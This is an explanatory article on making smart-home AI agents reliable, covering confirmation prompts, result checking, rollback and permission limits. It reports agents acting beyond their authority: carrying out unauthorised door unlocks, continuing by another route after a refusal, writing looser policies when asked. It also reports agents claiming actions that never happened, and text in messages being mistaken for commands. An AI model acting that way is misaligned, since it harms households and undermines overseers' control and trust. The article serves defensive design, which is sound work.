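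Some evidence indicates that people use the chance to object. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users of software agents let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Those users were watching a screen, though, and someone who has just asked for a door to be locked may already be walking upstairs and miss the chance to object.

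A spoken code mainly checks who is asking, but the request for it can also reveal a misunderstanding if it names the device. In Google's sample dialogue, the user asks to unlock the door and the assistant replies, "Can I have your security code?" If the agent has chosen the back door by mistake, the user will supply the code without finding out. In Amazon's Japanese example, Alexa asks for the code for the front door, so a user who wanted a different door can stop.

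Confirming on a phone takes longest, especially if the phone is in another room, but its screen can show the full command and its lock helps establish who is approving it. It is also the only one of the four options that works away from home. Google sends users to the device's own app after too many wrong PINs.

With any of these forms, the agent has to interpret a refusal correctly. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, and the agent then continued in another way. A user who says no to unlocking the front door probably doesn't want the agent to let the visitor in through the garage.

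### What a prompt should contain

Users can catch a mistake only if the confirmation prompt reveals it. If the agent turns "lock the back door" into an unlock command and then asks "Are you sure?", the user will say yes, because they are sure about what they asked for. A better prompt is "Unlock the back door? Anyone will be able to come in until someone locks it." It names the device, the change and the consequence, so the user can hear that the change is wrong.

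In the weaker of two examples in Google's documentation, a user asks to dim the living room light. The assistant says it is dimming that light and asks "Are you sure?", but doesn't mention that the command sets the brightness to 12. In the stronger example, the user asks only to switch the air conditioner to heating, and the assistant asks whether to "set the heat on the air conditioner to 28 degrees". A user who expected 21 °C would notice the problem.

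In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the content of a confirmation prompt matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions by an office agent, such as emailing a file. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set at the start. Each participant saw one of four prompts and made 12 decisions.

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
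|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Command, original restriction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but with 20 people per prompt, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People also rejected legitimate actions slightly more often as the prompts became more detailed, and the formula doesn't account for those rejections.

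The longest prompts took about twice as long as the short one, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If 2% of actions are mistakes, and the short prompt catches 45% of them but causes a delay equivalent to 0.5 units of harm, its net benefit is 0.02 × 0.45 × 100 − 0.5 = 0.4 when a mistake does 100 units of harm. A prompt that states the consequence, catches 76% of mistakes and takes twice as long has a net benefit of 0.5, which is hardly better. When the harm is 720, as for unlocking a door, the net benefits are 6.0 and 9.9. Spoken prompts in a home should be much shorter than the ones in this study, but the same trade-off applies.

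Hossain and colleagues also recommend that software take the details in the confirmation prompt from the command that will actually run, not from the agent's description of it. A language model that has confused two doors might name the right one in the prompt and still unlock the wrong one. If the command changes after the user has approved it, the software should ask again.

### Whether people read the prompts

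Repetition makes people pay less attention, an effect called *habituation*. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in the visual processing centre fell significantly as people saw security warnings repeatedly. Attention recovered after a break, and changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline. The paper also describes a study in which 53% of participants ignored security warnings on an online banking site and entered their passwords.

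*Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021) cites a finding that people who have learned to ignore one warning also pay less attention to new ones that look similar. If the same holds for speech, a household that hears "Are you sure?" about its lamps every evening may pay less attention to the same question about the front door. An agent could use a different sound or wording for prompts about locks and ovens.

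The largest recent figures come from Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. Neither figure shows that users have stopped reading the prompts, because users who checked every command perfectly would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless.

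Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate of 13.6%, the prompt in the first example has a net value of 0.02 × 0.136 × 100 − 0.5 = −0.23, so it does more harm than good.

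The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check to replace the prompts. A dangerous shell command can be hard to recognise, but "unlock the back door" is easy to understand and compare with what the user said a few seconds ago. People at home probably notice more mistakes than the testers did, but researchers don't seem to have measured how many.

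### Fewer prompts or more

People who find prompts tiresome often switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. If a household turns off all prompts to avoid confirming changes to lamps, the agent can also operate the locks without asking.

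Suppose a household gives 20 commands a day, 19 for lamps and one to unlock the front door. If the agent asks users to confirm every command and they notice only 20% of mistakes, the prompts prevent about 2.9 units of harm a day but impose a burden of 10 units. If it asks only about the unlocking and they notice 90% of mistakes, the prompts prevent 13 units of harm a day and impose a burden of 0.5 units.

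Developers can eliminate many confirmation prompts by giving the agent a safe area where it can act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code produced 84% fewer prompts when it could run commands freely inside a *sandbox*, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. In a home, the safe area could be lamps and speakers. The agent could also ask the user to approve a whole plan once instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans need changes more often.

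An automatic check can also reduce confirmation prompts. Anthropic's second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but it is weaker on actions the user might have wanted. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, it missed 17%, mostly because it wrongly judged that the user had agreed. A home agent would face the same difficulty with "let the plumber in", which may not cover leaving the door unlocked all morning.

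But fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Others first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and saw 10.9 prompts on average, but they blocked 40% of the unrequested actions. When prompted about one, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the first group.

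People may have felt that the risk was under control because they had written the rules themselves. They spent only about two minutes making decisions, so habituation had little time to develop, and some may have just wanted the lounge pass. The study still gives developers a reason not to rely on a household's own "ask" rules for the front door.

Long tasks can also benefit from extra checks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that decides when to ask for confirmation based on the agent's error rate and the time needed to check and redo work. With 48 participants supervising simulated agents, its checks cut average task time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. An agent preparing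 a house for a two-week holiday could therefore confirm its plan before turning off appliances. Zhou and colleagues measured only time, and they suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

The formula supports that suggestion for unlocking the front door. Even if users notice only 5% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts, a confirmation has a net value of 0.02 × 0.05 × 720 − 0.5 = 0.22. For the living room light, the net value is close to −0.5 even if users notice every mistake.

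## Verifying the result, recovering from errors and undoing actions

Even when the user has approved the right command, the device may not carry it out. A radio message can get lost, a lock can jam, or a lamp can acknowledge a command but stay off. The agent then has to notice the failure, decide whether to try again, and sometimes reverse what it has already done.

### Reading back the result

Sending a command, receiving an acknowledgement and changing a device are three separate events, and each one justifies a different reply.

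| What the agent knows | What it can truthfully say |
|---|---|
| It sent the command | "I've asked the living room light to dim" |
| The lamp acknowledged the command | "The living room light accepted the command" |
| A new reading shows the change | "The living room light is at 40%" |

An agent that gives the third reply too early can confirm an action that never happened, which is what owners of Google's smartwatches saw from Gemini. To avoid this, the agent can follow six steps, shown here for "dim the living room light to 40%":

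1. Read the lamp's state and save it, in case the user wants it back.
2. Send the command, with a fixed value.
3. Wait as long as the change should take, such as three seconds for a slow fade.
4. Read the state again, from the lamp itself and not from a stored copy.
5. Compare the reading with the target, allowing for rounding, so that 40.2% counts as 40%.
6. Report what the second reading showed.

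The wait depends on the device. A thermostat should show its new setting almost at once, but the room may take an hour to reach it, so the agent can confirm the setting and say that the room is still warming up. For a device that never reports back, such as a fan controlled by infrared, the first reply in the table is the only truthful one.

An ordinary program can read the device's state and compare it with the requested state, which takes a fraction of a second per reading and needs no extra call to the model. When a user asks the agent to dim a lamp, for example, the lamp dims before the check, so the check delays only the spoken reply.

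Reading a device's state too soon after a command causes false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 commands fail silently and the check detects 19 of them. Suppose it also reports a failure for 1% of the 980 commands that worked, because the device was slow to update its state. That makes about 10 false alarms, so about a third of the failure messages would be wrong. A second reading a few seconds later would remove most of the false alarms.

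Reading a device's state after a command shows only what the device reports. A lamp with a dead bulb can report that it is on, and a lock can report an extended bolt while the door is ajar. A light sensor would detect the first problem, and a contact sensor on the door frame would detect the second. Reading the state also won't reveal that the agent dimmed the wrong lamp, so the agent's reply should name the device it changed.

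### When no acknowledgement arrives

When a command gets no reply, the agent can't tell without checking the device whether the command never arrived or the device acted and only the acknowledgement was lost. The agent should resend the command in the first case, but in the second, resending would repeat the action.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes software that, when a response is missing or unclear, waits and then checks whether the action took effect. If it did, the software stops. If it didn't, the software sends the command again with the same identifying key, so that a server that supports such keys will ignore a duplicate. If the result of the check is unclear, the software waits and checks again. The check has to cover every part of the request, because an air conditioner that is on may still be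 in the wrong mode.

In 300 simulated runs of two office tasks, this method produced far fewer duplicate actions than plain retrying, with a similar success rate. But the published algorithm accepts any response marked as a success without checking it, so it would miss a false acknowledgement. It also returns "failure" after its last retry without checking whether that retry worked. A home agent built this way could lock the front door on its last retry and then report that the door had failed to lock.

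*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a lost acknowledgement. It ran tasks in business software, such as renewing a subscription, in pairs, with one normal run and one in which the server carried out a command but its acknowledgement never arrived. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but when a normal run succeeded, the paired run with the fault succeeded only 46.7% of the time. When the software simply resent the command after an error, it duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

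Newer models did no better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of normal runs, but with plain retries it recovered in only 21% of the matching runs where an acknowledgement was lost. This probably reflects the retry software more than the model, since the software resent commands automatically. When every server recognised and ignored repeated commands, Gemini and a second commercial model recovered in 97% of cases, with no duplicates.

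Smart homes need protection against duplicate commands less often than payment systems do, because repeating many home commands, such as "set to off", has no further effect. The protection still matters for devices such as a cat feeder that dispenses a portion of food with each command.

Sah and colleagues also interrupted some commands partway through. Plain retrying and duplicate detection never led to a recovery in these cases. Checking before retrying worked for one of the four tasks but failed for the other three, partly because the check couldn't detect the half-finished work and partly because the agent had no command to repair it. The same problems may arise with a garage door that has stopped halfway, because its sensor may not be able to report "half open" and the agent may have no command that is safe to send from there.

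### Whether agents find their own mistakes

Agents in SimuHome often recovered from mistakes that produced an error message, but scheduled actions don't return one. Seo and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether GPT-4.1 could still repair its failed schedules.

In the first, the simulator prompted the agent every five minutes to review its schedule until the scheduled commands ran, then asked it to check the home. The agent could inspect every device and cancel or replace its plan, but nobody told it whether anything was wrong. In the second, a simulated user told the agent that the device was not in the expected state.

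| Type of request | Original failures | Repaired after reviewing its own work | Repaired after a failure notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a stated time | 25 | 2 (8%) | 15 (60%) |
| When a device finishes | 27 | 5 (18.5%) | 15 (56%) |
| Coordinated machines | 33 | 0 | 22 (67%) |

Across all three types, the model repaired 7 of 85 failures by reviewing its own work and 52 after a one-sentence notice. The reviews averaged 27 to 64 steps, compared with 4 to 7 for the notices. The model could usually correct a plan once it knew the plan had failed, so its main weakness was noticing failures. Counting the repairs as successes would raise its score on actions at a stated time from 50% to 80%, and on coordinated machines from 34% to 78%, though the repaired actions would come late.

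Seo and colleagues call the failure notice unrealistic because the simulator had access to the user's goal, which a real home doesn't have. But a home platform can detect when a device rejects a scheduled command, and it could pass that error to the agent. These errors would reveal some of the wrong device commands behind these failures, but not the wrong times, because a command sent at the wrong time produces no error.

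They also suggest that an agent rehearse its plan in a simulator before carrying it out in the home. Suppose the agent schedules the dishwasher's programme for 19:25 but forgets to switch the machine on first. A simulator that simulates an hour in a few seconds would show the dishwasher still idle at 19:26, and the agent could add the missing command. Nobody has yet tested this on SimuHome's tasks.

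The self-review experiment gives a reason to doubt that a rehearsal would help, because the agent missed most of its mistakes even though it could see the state of the home after its commands had run. A rehearsal would probably help only if the simulator explicitly reported rejected commands and missed targets, as the failure notice did. The simulator would also need an accurate copy of the home, and it couldn't predict events such as someone pausing the washing machine at 19:10.

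Some failures start in the home itself, such as a power cut or two sensors that disagree. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* includes a small test of how models respond to these. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 50 cases in ten categories, including cloud outages, automations that stop partway and threats to life, and the researchers checked each one. The F1 scores on the 25 cases used for testing are low, mostly between 40% and 49%.

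The six models averaged 43.4% when they answered once, 43.5% with an ordinary agent loop, and 42.3% with a loop that also reflects on its mistakes. The researchers conclude that agents working in rounds generally do better at these tasks than models that answer once, and they recommend agents for handling failures, but these figures don't support that. With only 25 cases, the 95% interval around a typical score extends about nine points in each direction, so the test could not detect a modest improvement or decline.

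### When only some of the commands work

A request that involves several devices can partly succeed. If five devices each respond correctly 98% of the time, independently of one another, all five respond correctly about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). In a household that runs such a routine every night, at least one device would fail on about 35 nights a year.

Retrying each failed command once would cut the chance of failure per device to 0.02² = 0.0004, so the whole routine would fail less than one night a year. This only works for brief faults such as radio interference, and not for lasting ones such as a flat battery in a lock.

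Database programmers deal with partial failure by making a group of changes *atomic*, meaning that either all of them take effect or none do. *Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) adapts this to homes. In its example, a cooling routine closes the window and turns on the air conditioner. If the window jams open, running the air conditioner would waste energy, so the SafeHome system stops the routine and reverses any commands that have already run.

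Requiring every command to succeed would be too strict for many routines, so users can mark each command as "must" or "best-effort". When someone leaves for work, the door must lock, but a lamp that doesn't respond shouldn't stop the routine. If each of five commands succeeds 98% of the time, the routine completes 90% of the time when all five are "must" and 98% of the time when only the lock is. The agent then tells the user which lamps stayed on.

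SafeHome also keeps routines from interfering with each other. Ahsan and colleagues imagine a robotic dustbin that rolls out through the garage on Monday nights. While it is moving, somebody says "good night", which triggers a routine that closes the garage door on it. SafeHome reserves each device for one routine at a time, but lets another routine use it when the first doesn't need it. In simulations based partly on records from three real homes, its fastest mode was at most 23% slower than running every command at once, and the home always ended up in a state that running the routines one after another could have produced.

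A lost command does more harm when software records it as done. *Transactuations* (Sengupta, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a security app that sounds an alarm when it detects an intruder and then records the alarm as active. If interference blocks the command, the alarm stays silent but is still recorded as active, so the app does nothing when the sensors detect the intruder again.

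They analysed the code of 182 smart home apps and found that 99 could misbehave in some such way after a failure, though the analysis doesn't show how often this happens. Their solution links each note to the command it describes, so the app updates the note only if enough of the devices responded. The solution never reverses a physical change, because somebody may have seen the change and acted on it, and because some changes, such as pouring water from a dispenser, cannot be undone.

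Language model agents can make the same mistake in conversation. If an agent says "the front door is locked" without checking, that sentence stays in its prompt, and the agent may rely on it when someone asks about the door an hour later.

### Which actions an agent can undo

*Rollback* returns devices to the state they were in before an action. When an action can't be rolled back, a *compensating action* may reduce its effects. Home actions fall into four groups.

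| Group | Example of a mistake | What the agent can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Dims the wrong lamp | Restore the old brightness |
| Slowly reversible | Heats the living room to 26 °C | Restore the old setting and wait for the room to cool |
| Only compensable | Runs the garden sprinklers for 15 minutes | Stop them and skip the next watering |
| Irreversible | Broadcasts a private message to every speaker | Tell the user what happened |

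Whether a mistake can be undone can depend on timing. If the agent wrongly unlocks the front door and locks it again two seconds later while the owner watches, the mistake is reversible in practice, but it may not be if the door stays unlocked all afternoon in an empty house.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers a similar scale for software agents, with five classes from "no effect" to "irreversible". It counts an action as fully restorable only if the agent saved the old state and has permission to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The scale suits offices better than homes because it puts every change of physical state in the second most serious class, for which the agent should ask permission each time. An agent that followed it literally would have to ask before switching on a lamp. People may also disagree about the classes. When Sufi reviewed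 148 tools with AI assistance, the ratings matched the existing labels for only 75.

Letting users undo an agent's actions is attractive because people often find it easier to judge a result than a plan. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for agents that write code or send messages, and proposes letting the agent act first and giving the user a way to reverse the result. For actions that can't be undone, it recommends limiting the possible damage in advance. The argument works well for lamps, where the user sees the result immediately. It works less well for heating, where the result takes an hour to appear, and it doesn't work for a door that unlocks while everyone is asleep, because nobody is awake to notice.

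Several later systems prepare in advance to undo their actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step when it plans a task, then runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions taken. Reverse order also matters in a home. To undo "switch on the dishwasher, then start the programme", the agent should stop the programme before it cuts the power.

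A system can also wrongly treat an action as having nothing to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) records every tool call and looks up a matching compensating action when a task fails. If it finds no match, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is harmless for a tool that reads the temperature, but if a developer forgot to pair "unlock" with "lock", the system would finish its recovery with the door still unlocked. A safer default would be to stop and tell the user.

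*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of some kind in only 27 of 435 works, and many fewer could reverse an effect outside the agent's own records. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that software can always restore an agent's notes to an earlier point, but it can reverse changes to the world only if the particular actions allow it. For example, clearing a conversation leaves the heating at whatever temperature the agent set.

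### A "good night" routine that fails halfway

Suppose we add a kitchen light to the example home's original four devices. At 23:00 somebody says "good night", and the agent starts a routine with five commands. It turns off the kitchen light, turns off the living room light and lowers the heating to 17 °C. When it tries to lock the front door, the lock reports that its bolt is stuck, so the agent pauses before turning off the balcony light. Meanwhile, someone has used the wall switch to turn the living room light back on at 20%.

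If the agent treated the routine as all-or-nothing, it would restore everything to its state at 22:59. The kitchen lighting would come back on, the heating would return to 21 °C, and the living room light would go from 20% back to 40%. The door would still be unlocked. *IoTRepair* (2020), which returns faulty smart homes to a saved checkpoint, handles failures of its own repairs this way, resetting all the devices if any of them doesn't respond.

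Here the agent should keep the changes that worked, since turning off the kitchen light is useful whether or not the door is locked. It can read the lock's state, try once more and, if that fails, tell the user, "The front door didn't lock because the bolt is stuck. I've left the balcony light on so you can check it." It shouldn't say that the living room light is off, because a fresh reading shows it at 20% brightness.

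Now suppose the user replies, "Cancel that, we're staying up." This time they do want a rollback, but presumably not of the lamp that somebody has just adjusted. The agent can protect that change by restoring a device only if it still has the value that the routine gave it.

| Device | Before | Routine's value | Now | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen light | on | off | off | Turns it on |
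| Living room light | 40% | off | 20% | Leaves it alone |
| Thermostat | 21 °C | 17 °C | 17 °C | Sets it to 21 °C |
| Front door | unlocked | locked (failed) | unlocked | Nothing |
| Balcony light | 80% | off (not sent) | 80% | Nothing |

Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of rule on files and databases. Restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases that had them. A rule that restored the file only if nobody had changed it since kept those edits every time, but it also left the agent's mistake in place. In a database, reversing a change only where the agent's value was still present restored the old value when it was safe and left newer values alone. They made the changes one after another, so they didn't test what happens when a person and an agent change the same thing at the same moment.

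SafeHome has a version of this protection: it doesn't undo changes to a device that another routine has used more recently. But it infers each device's current state from its own log of commands instead of reading it from the device. The log has no entry for the wall switch, so SafeHome would set the living room light to 40%. The agent needs to read the current state of every device before it undoes anything.

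Even a fresh reading can mislead the agent. If the person had found their glasses and turned the lamp off again, the lamp's state would be "off", the same value the routine set, so the agent would turn it on. To avoid this, the agent has to know when each device last changed and what changed it. The commands that restore the earlier settings can also fail, so the agent should check the state of the kitchen light and the thermostat before saying it has cancelled the routine.

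### How people repair a failed request

When an assistant gets something wrong, the user usually takes the first step to fix it. In *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces*, Myers and colleagues (2018) observed 12 people using a voice-controlled calendar over three sessions. The software most often failed by misunderstanding what people said, but other problems were more likely to frustrate or confuse them. People tried tactics such as speaking more clearly, simplifying the request or rephrasing it. They tended to guess what might work rather than use the on-screen help or recall what had worked before.

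When the assistant says only "Sorry, something went wrong," users can reasonably guess that it misheard them and repeat the command more loudly. If it says "The bolt is stuck," they know to go to the door.

An assistant can also start the repair. Cuadra and colleagues (2021), in *My Bad!*, had 101 people give Alexa four tasks. For some participants, the study had Alexa make mistakes, such as playing heavy metal when they had asked for relaxing music. For some, Alexa then asked whether it had got the request wrong. Asking greatly improved people's opinion of the assistant after a mistake. It lowered their opinion when there had been no mistake, but by a smaller amount.

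That comparison doesn't mean an assistant should ask after every command. If 95% of commands succeed, the question would be unnecessary 19 times out of 20, and many small annoyances could outweigh a few large benefits. Reading back the device state lets the agent interrupt the user mainly when something has failed. It won't catch the heavy metal mistake, because the speaker carried out the agent's command correctly.

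An agent also has to expect users to fix a problem themselves and repeat the command. Someone who hears that the door didn't lock may free the bolt and say "good night" again. If the agent restarts the whole routine, it will turn off the living room light while somebody is still using it. If the agent has kept a record of which commands succeeded, it can lock the door, turn off the balcony light and leave the living room light on.

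## Setting limits on what the agent may do by itself

Some of an agent's mistakes are easy to reverse, such as setting a lamp to the wrong brightness, but others can't be undone, such as leaving the front door unlocked all afternoon. A household therefore has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone. It can start by allowing a few harmless ones and add others as the agent proves reliable.

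### Granting authority in steps

| Step | Example | What the household needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Read device states | Report whether the front door is locked | Answers that match what people find when they check |
| Reversible one-time actions | Dim the living room light | A low failure rate on that kind of device |
| Standing rules | Turn off the balcony light at 23:00 | A low failure rate on rules, and a preview of each one |
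| Risky actions with confirmation | Unlock the front door | A prompt that the platform enforces, and users who notice mistakes |
| Never delegated | Delete the lock's log, or widen the agent's own permissions | Nothing would be enough |

Permission to create standing rules should come after permission to take one-time actions, because a wrong rule repeats its mistake each time it runs. The best models in *SMH-Bench* got only about 70% of rules right, so for now an agent should draft rules and let the user decide whether to activate them. The platform can also give each rule an expiry date to limit the harm from mistakes the user misses.

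In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose similar steps for agents that do professional work. The agent first observes, then writes drafts, and finally works alone, and it must earn each step separately for each skill. Promotion requires few human corrections, a person's approval, and a lower correction rate than three test periods earlier. An agent that never needed correcting could not meet the last condition, so a fixed limit on the correction rate would suit a home better.

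They also warn that few corrections may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting occasional errors to find out. A home platform could sometimes ask permission to change the wrong lamp and see whether anyone objects.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. A household can calculate such a requirement from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose it accepts 10 units of expected harm a month from each kind of command, with a unit again worth ten seconds of its time. If it gives a command k times a month and each failure does harm H, the highest acceptable failure rate is 10/(k × H). As before, dividing 3 by that rate gives the number of failure-free trials needed.

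| Command | Times a day | Harm if wrong | Highest failure rate | Trials needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim a light | 19 | 0.8 | 2.2% | 137 | 1 week |
| Set the thermostat | 2 | 5 | 3.3% | 90 | 6 weeks |
| Lock the front door | 1 | 30 | 1.1% | 270 | 9 months |
| Unlock the front door | 1 | 720 | 0.05% | 6,480 | 18 years |

The household can find out within about a week whether to let the agent dim lamps by itself, but it can't collect enough evidence to let the agent unlock the door without confirmation. A manufacturer could gather 6,480 trials from many homes in a day, but those trials might be weak evidence of how reliable the agent is in this home, which may have different rooms and devices.

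### When to withdraw authority

Weber and Taneja's system automatically withdraws the agent's authority when the correction rate passes a limit, but only a person can restore it. A rate is a sensible trigger for lamps, where occasional failures are normal, but an agent should lose authority over a lock after unlocking it even once without being asked.

Owners may also need to reduce an agent's authority when it has made no mistakes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested in calm markets. If the market collapses, those tests no longer justify letting it trade alone. The proposed software records which evidence supports each permission, so a change that invalidates some of the evidence affects only the permissions that depended on it. Shajari tested the software only in simulated trading.

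If a household installed a new thermostat, the agent's permission to control the heating would drop back one step, but its permission to control the lamps wouldn't change. A new language model would put every permission in doubt, and companies update their models often. The company could rerun a standard set of tests after each update so that households don't have to set permissions from scratch.

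Shajari also argues for checking permission both when somebody approves an action and when it takes effect. Suppose that on Sunday a user approves a rule to unlock the door for the plumber on Monday, then bars the agent from the lock on Sunday evening. If the platform checked permission only when it saved the rule, the door would still unlock on Monday.

### Devices, people, hours and values

A useful permission names more than a device. This is one possible set for the four-device home:

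| Action | Who may ask | Hours | Values | Most times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the lights | Anyone at home | Any | 0–100% | 10 a minute |
| Set the thermostat | Residents, and guests at home | Any | 18–23 °C | 6 a day |
| Lock the front door | Residents | Any | – | 10 a day |
| Unlock the front door | Adult residents, with a code | 7:00–22:00 | – | Once per approval |

The temperature range would have stopped Trail from setting the temperature to 26 °C when asked to "make it a bit warmer". The limit of one unlocking per approval would stop the faulty rule for the plumber's visit from unlocking the door every morning.

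He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, asked 425 people in the United States who should be allowed to use smart home functions. Each person was asked about one of 22 functions, such as playing music or viewing a camera, and chose "always", "sometimes" or "never" for six kinds of people. Averaged over all functions, 93.5% would always allow a spouse, 18.1% a visiting relative, 10.3% a babysitter and 0.7% a neighbour. For a child of about eight, 69.4% chose "never".

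Answers also differed between functions of the same device. People were much more willing to let others use a voice assistant to play music than to order goods. He and colleagues therefore recommend setting permissions by function, and suggest letting anyone who is at home adjust the lights. The choices were hypothetical, and each function had only about 19 respondents, so the study is more useful for choosing defaults than for predicting what a particular family wants.

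Existing products offer some of these limits. Apple lets guests operate chosen locks and doors only while they are at the home and only at scheduled times (*Share control of your home*). In Google's system, an administrator can let a member manage all device settings. That permission also covers devices added later, so a babysitter who was given it to adjust the thermostat would gain control of a new lock. Child accounts don't have this permission by default.

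Limits on what each person can do work only if the software can identify who is speaking. In homes with more than six members, Google recommends setting up voice recognition for children and guests first. A safer default is to give an unrecognised voice the fewest permissions, because a child or visitor may not have a voice profile. Limits can also depend on where a request is made. Home Assistant lets developers offer the model different tools depending on which device received the request, so a device in a child's bedroom could control only that room's lamps.

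### Why the model should not enforce its own limits

A developer could write all these limits into the model's instructions, but the model might not follow them. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that controls a front door lock and receives requests from other agents. The tests used four models with downloadable weights and ran two of them both with and without reasoning. The full policy required, among other things, a valid permission for the sender and a sign within the last 30 seconds that a resident was at home.

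| Safeguard | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1% |
| One-line rule to confirm that the resident is home | 91% | 4% |
| Full policy in the instructions | 25% | 17% |
| Second model as a checker | 18% | 9% |
| Ordinary program outside the model | 0% | 0% |

With the full policy, the models wrongly unlocked the door 183 times. In 177 of those cases they had already looked up the information that should have stopped them, so access to the facts was not the main problem. They often accepted values that were nearly right, including a third of the sensor readings that were one or two seconds too old. A reading 31 seconds old is hardly more dangerous than one 29 seconds old, so the 25% figure partly reflects harmless errors. But the models also accepted 14% of the values that were clearly wrong.

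The program took about a millisecond per decision, compared with 0.4 to 5.4 seconds for the models. Its perfect score shows that the code applies the policy correctly, but the policy can still have gaps. When Zhan and colleagues removed the two conditions about somebody being home, the program approved all 24 requests that those conditions would have blocked. A thief with a resident's phone could also satisfy the full policy. The experiment used compressed versions of the models and did not operate a real lock. Larger commercial models may follow instructions better.

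When the same models translated written rules into a policy for the program, they got 28 of 30 right at the first attempt and the other two after an error message. One of them, Mistral Small, had carried out 88% of unauthorised requests when it applied the policy itself, but it translated all five test policies correctly. An agent can therefore help a household write the limits, but it should not be able to relax them, because every model complied when Zhan and colleagues asked it to write a looser policy. A separate check rejected all 12 of those changes.

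Messages, web pages and calendar entries can contain text that the agent mistakes for a command from the household. The agent may use such text as information, but not as permission to act. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) applies this principle to contextual information in general. Zhan and colleagues' program checks only who sent the request, the requested action and the state of the home. It never reads the message, so a claim that a resident has given permission has no effect.

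The limit also has to protect the device whichever tool the agent uses, as *AC4A* (2026) argues for software agents generally. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that a script, a saved series of actions, becomes a tool the model can call. If a household hides the lock from the agent but offers it a "guests arriving" script that unlocks the door, the agent can still unlock it. Home Assistant also lets developers label a tool as "destructive", which informs the model but doesn't prevent it from using the tool.

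*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* describes a deployment that puts several limits outside the model. The researchers connected an agent to a Home Assistant system with a real light and some dummy devices, but no critical ones. The agent had a temporary access token that a user could revoke from the settings page, and only the tools the researchers had written for it. When they asked it for information from the operating system, it tried those tools and failed.

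Inside the home, though, the agent had considerable freedom. The researchers gave it a privileged user's access instead of Home Assistant's standard interface for language models, which they considered too limited because it excludes administrative tasks. That access is reasonable in a test with dummy devices, but a household with a real lock would be safer with the standard interface. Revoking the token stops only new calls, so any automation the agent had already saved would keep running until somebody deleted it.

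### Noticing danger without being asked

People may also want an agent to warn them when a tap is running or a door is open. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether language models can recognise such problems. Of its 4,400 cases, 2,000 are snapshots of a home's devices, such as an air conditioner cooling a room while a heater warms it. The other 2,400 are sequences of events, such as a tap that stays on after the resident seems to have left. Half of all the cases are normal, taken from recordings of real homes and from scenarios that GPT-5 wrote. The researchers made the faulty half by editing copies of normal cases.

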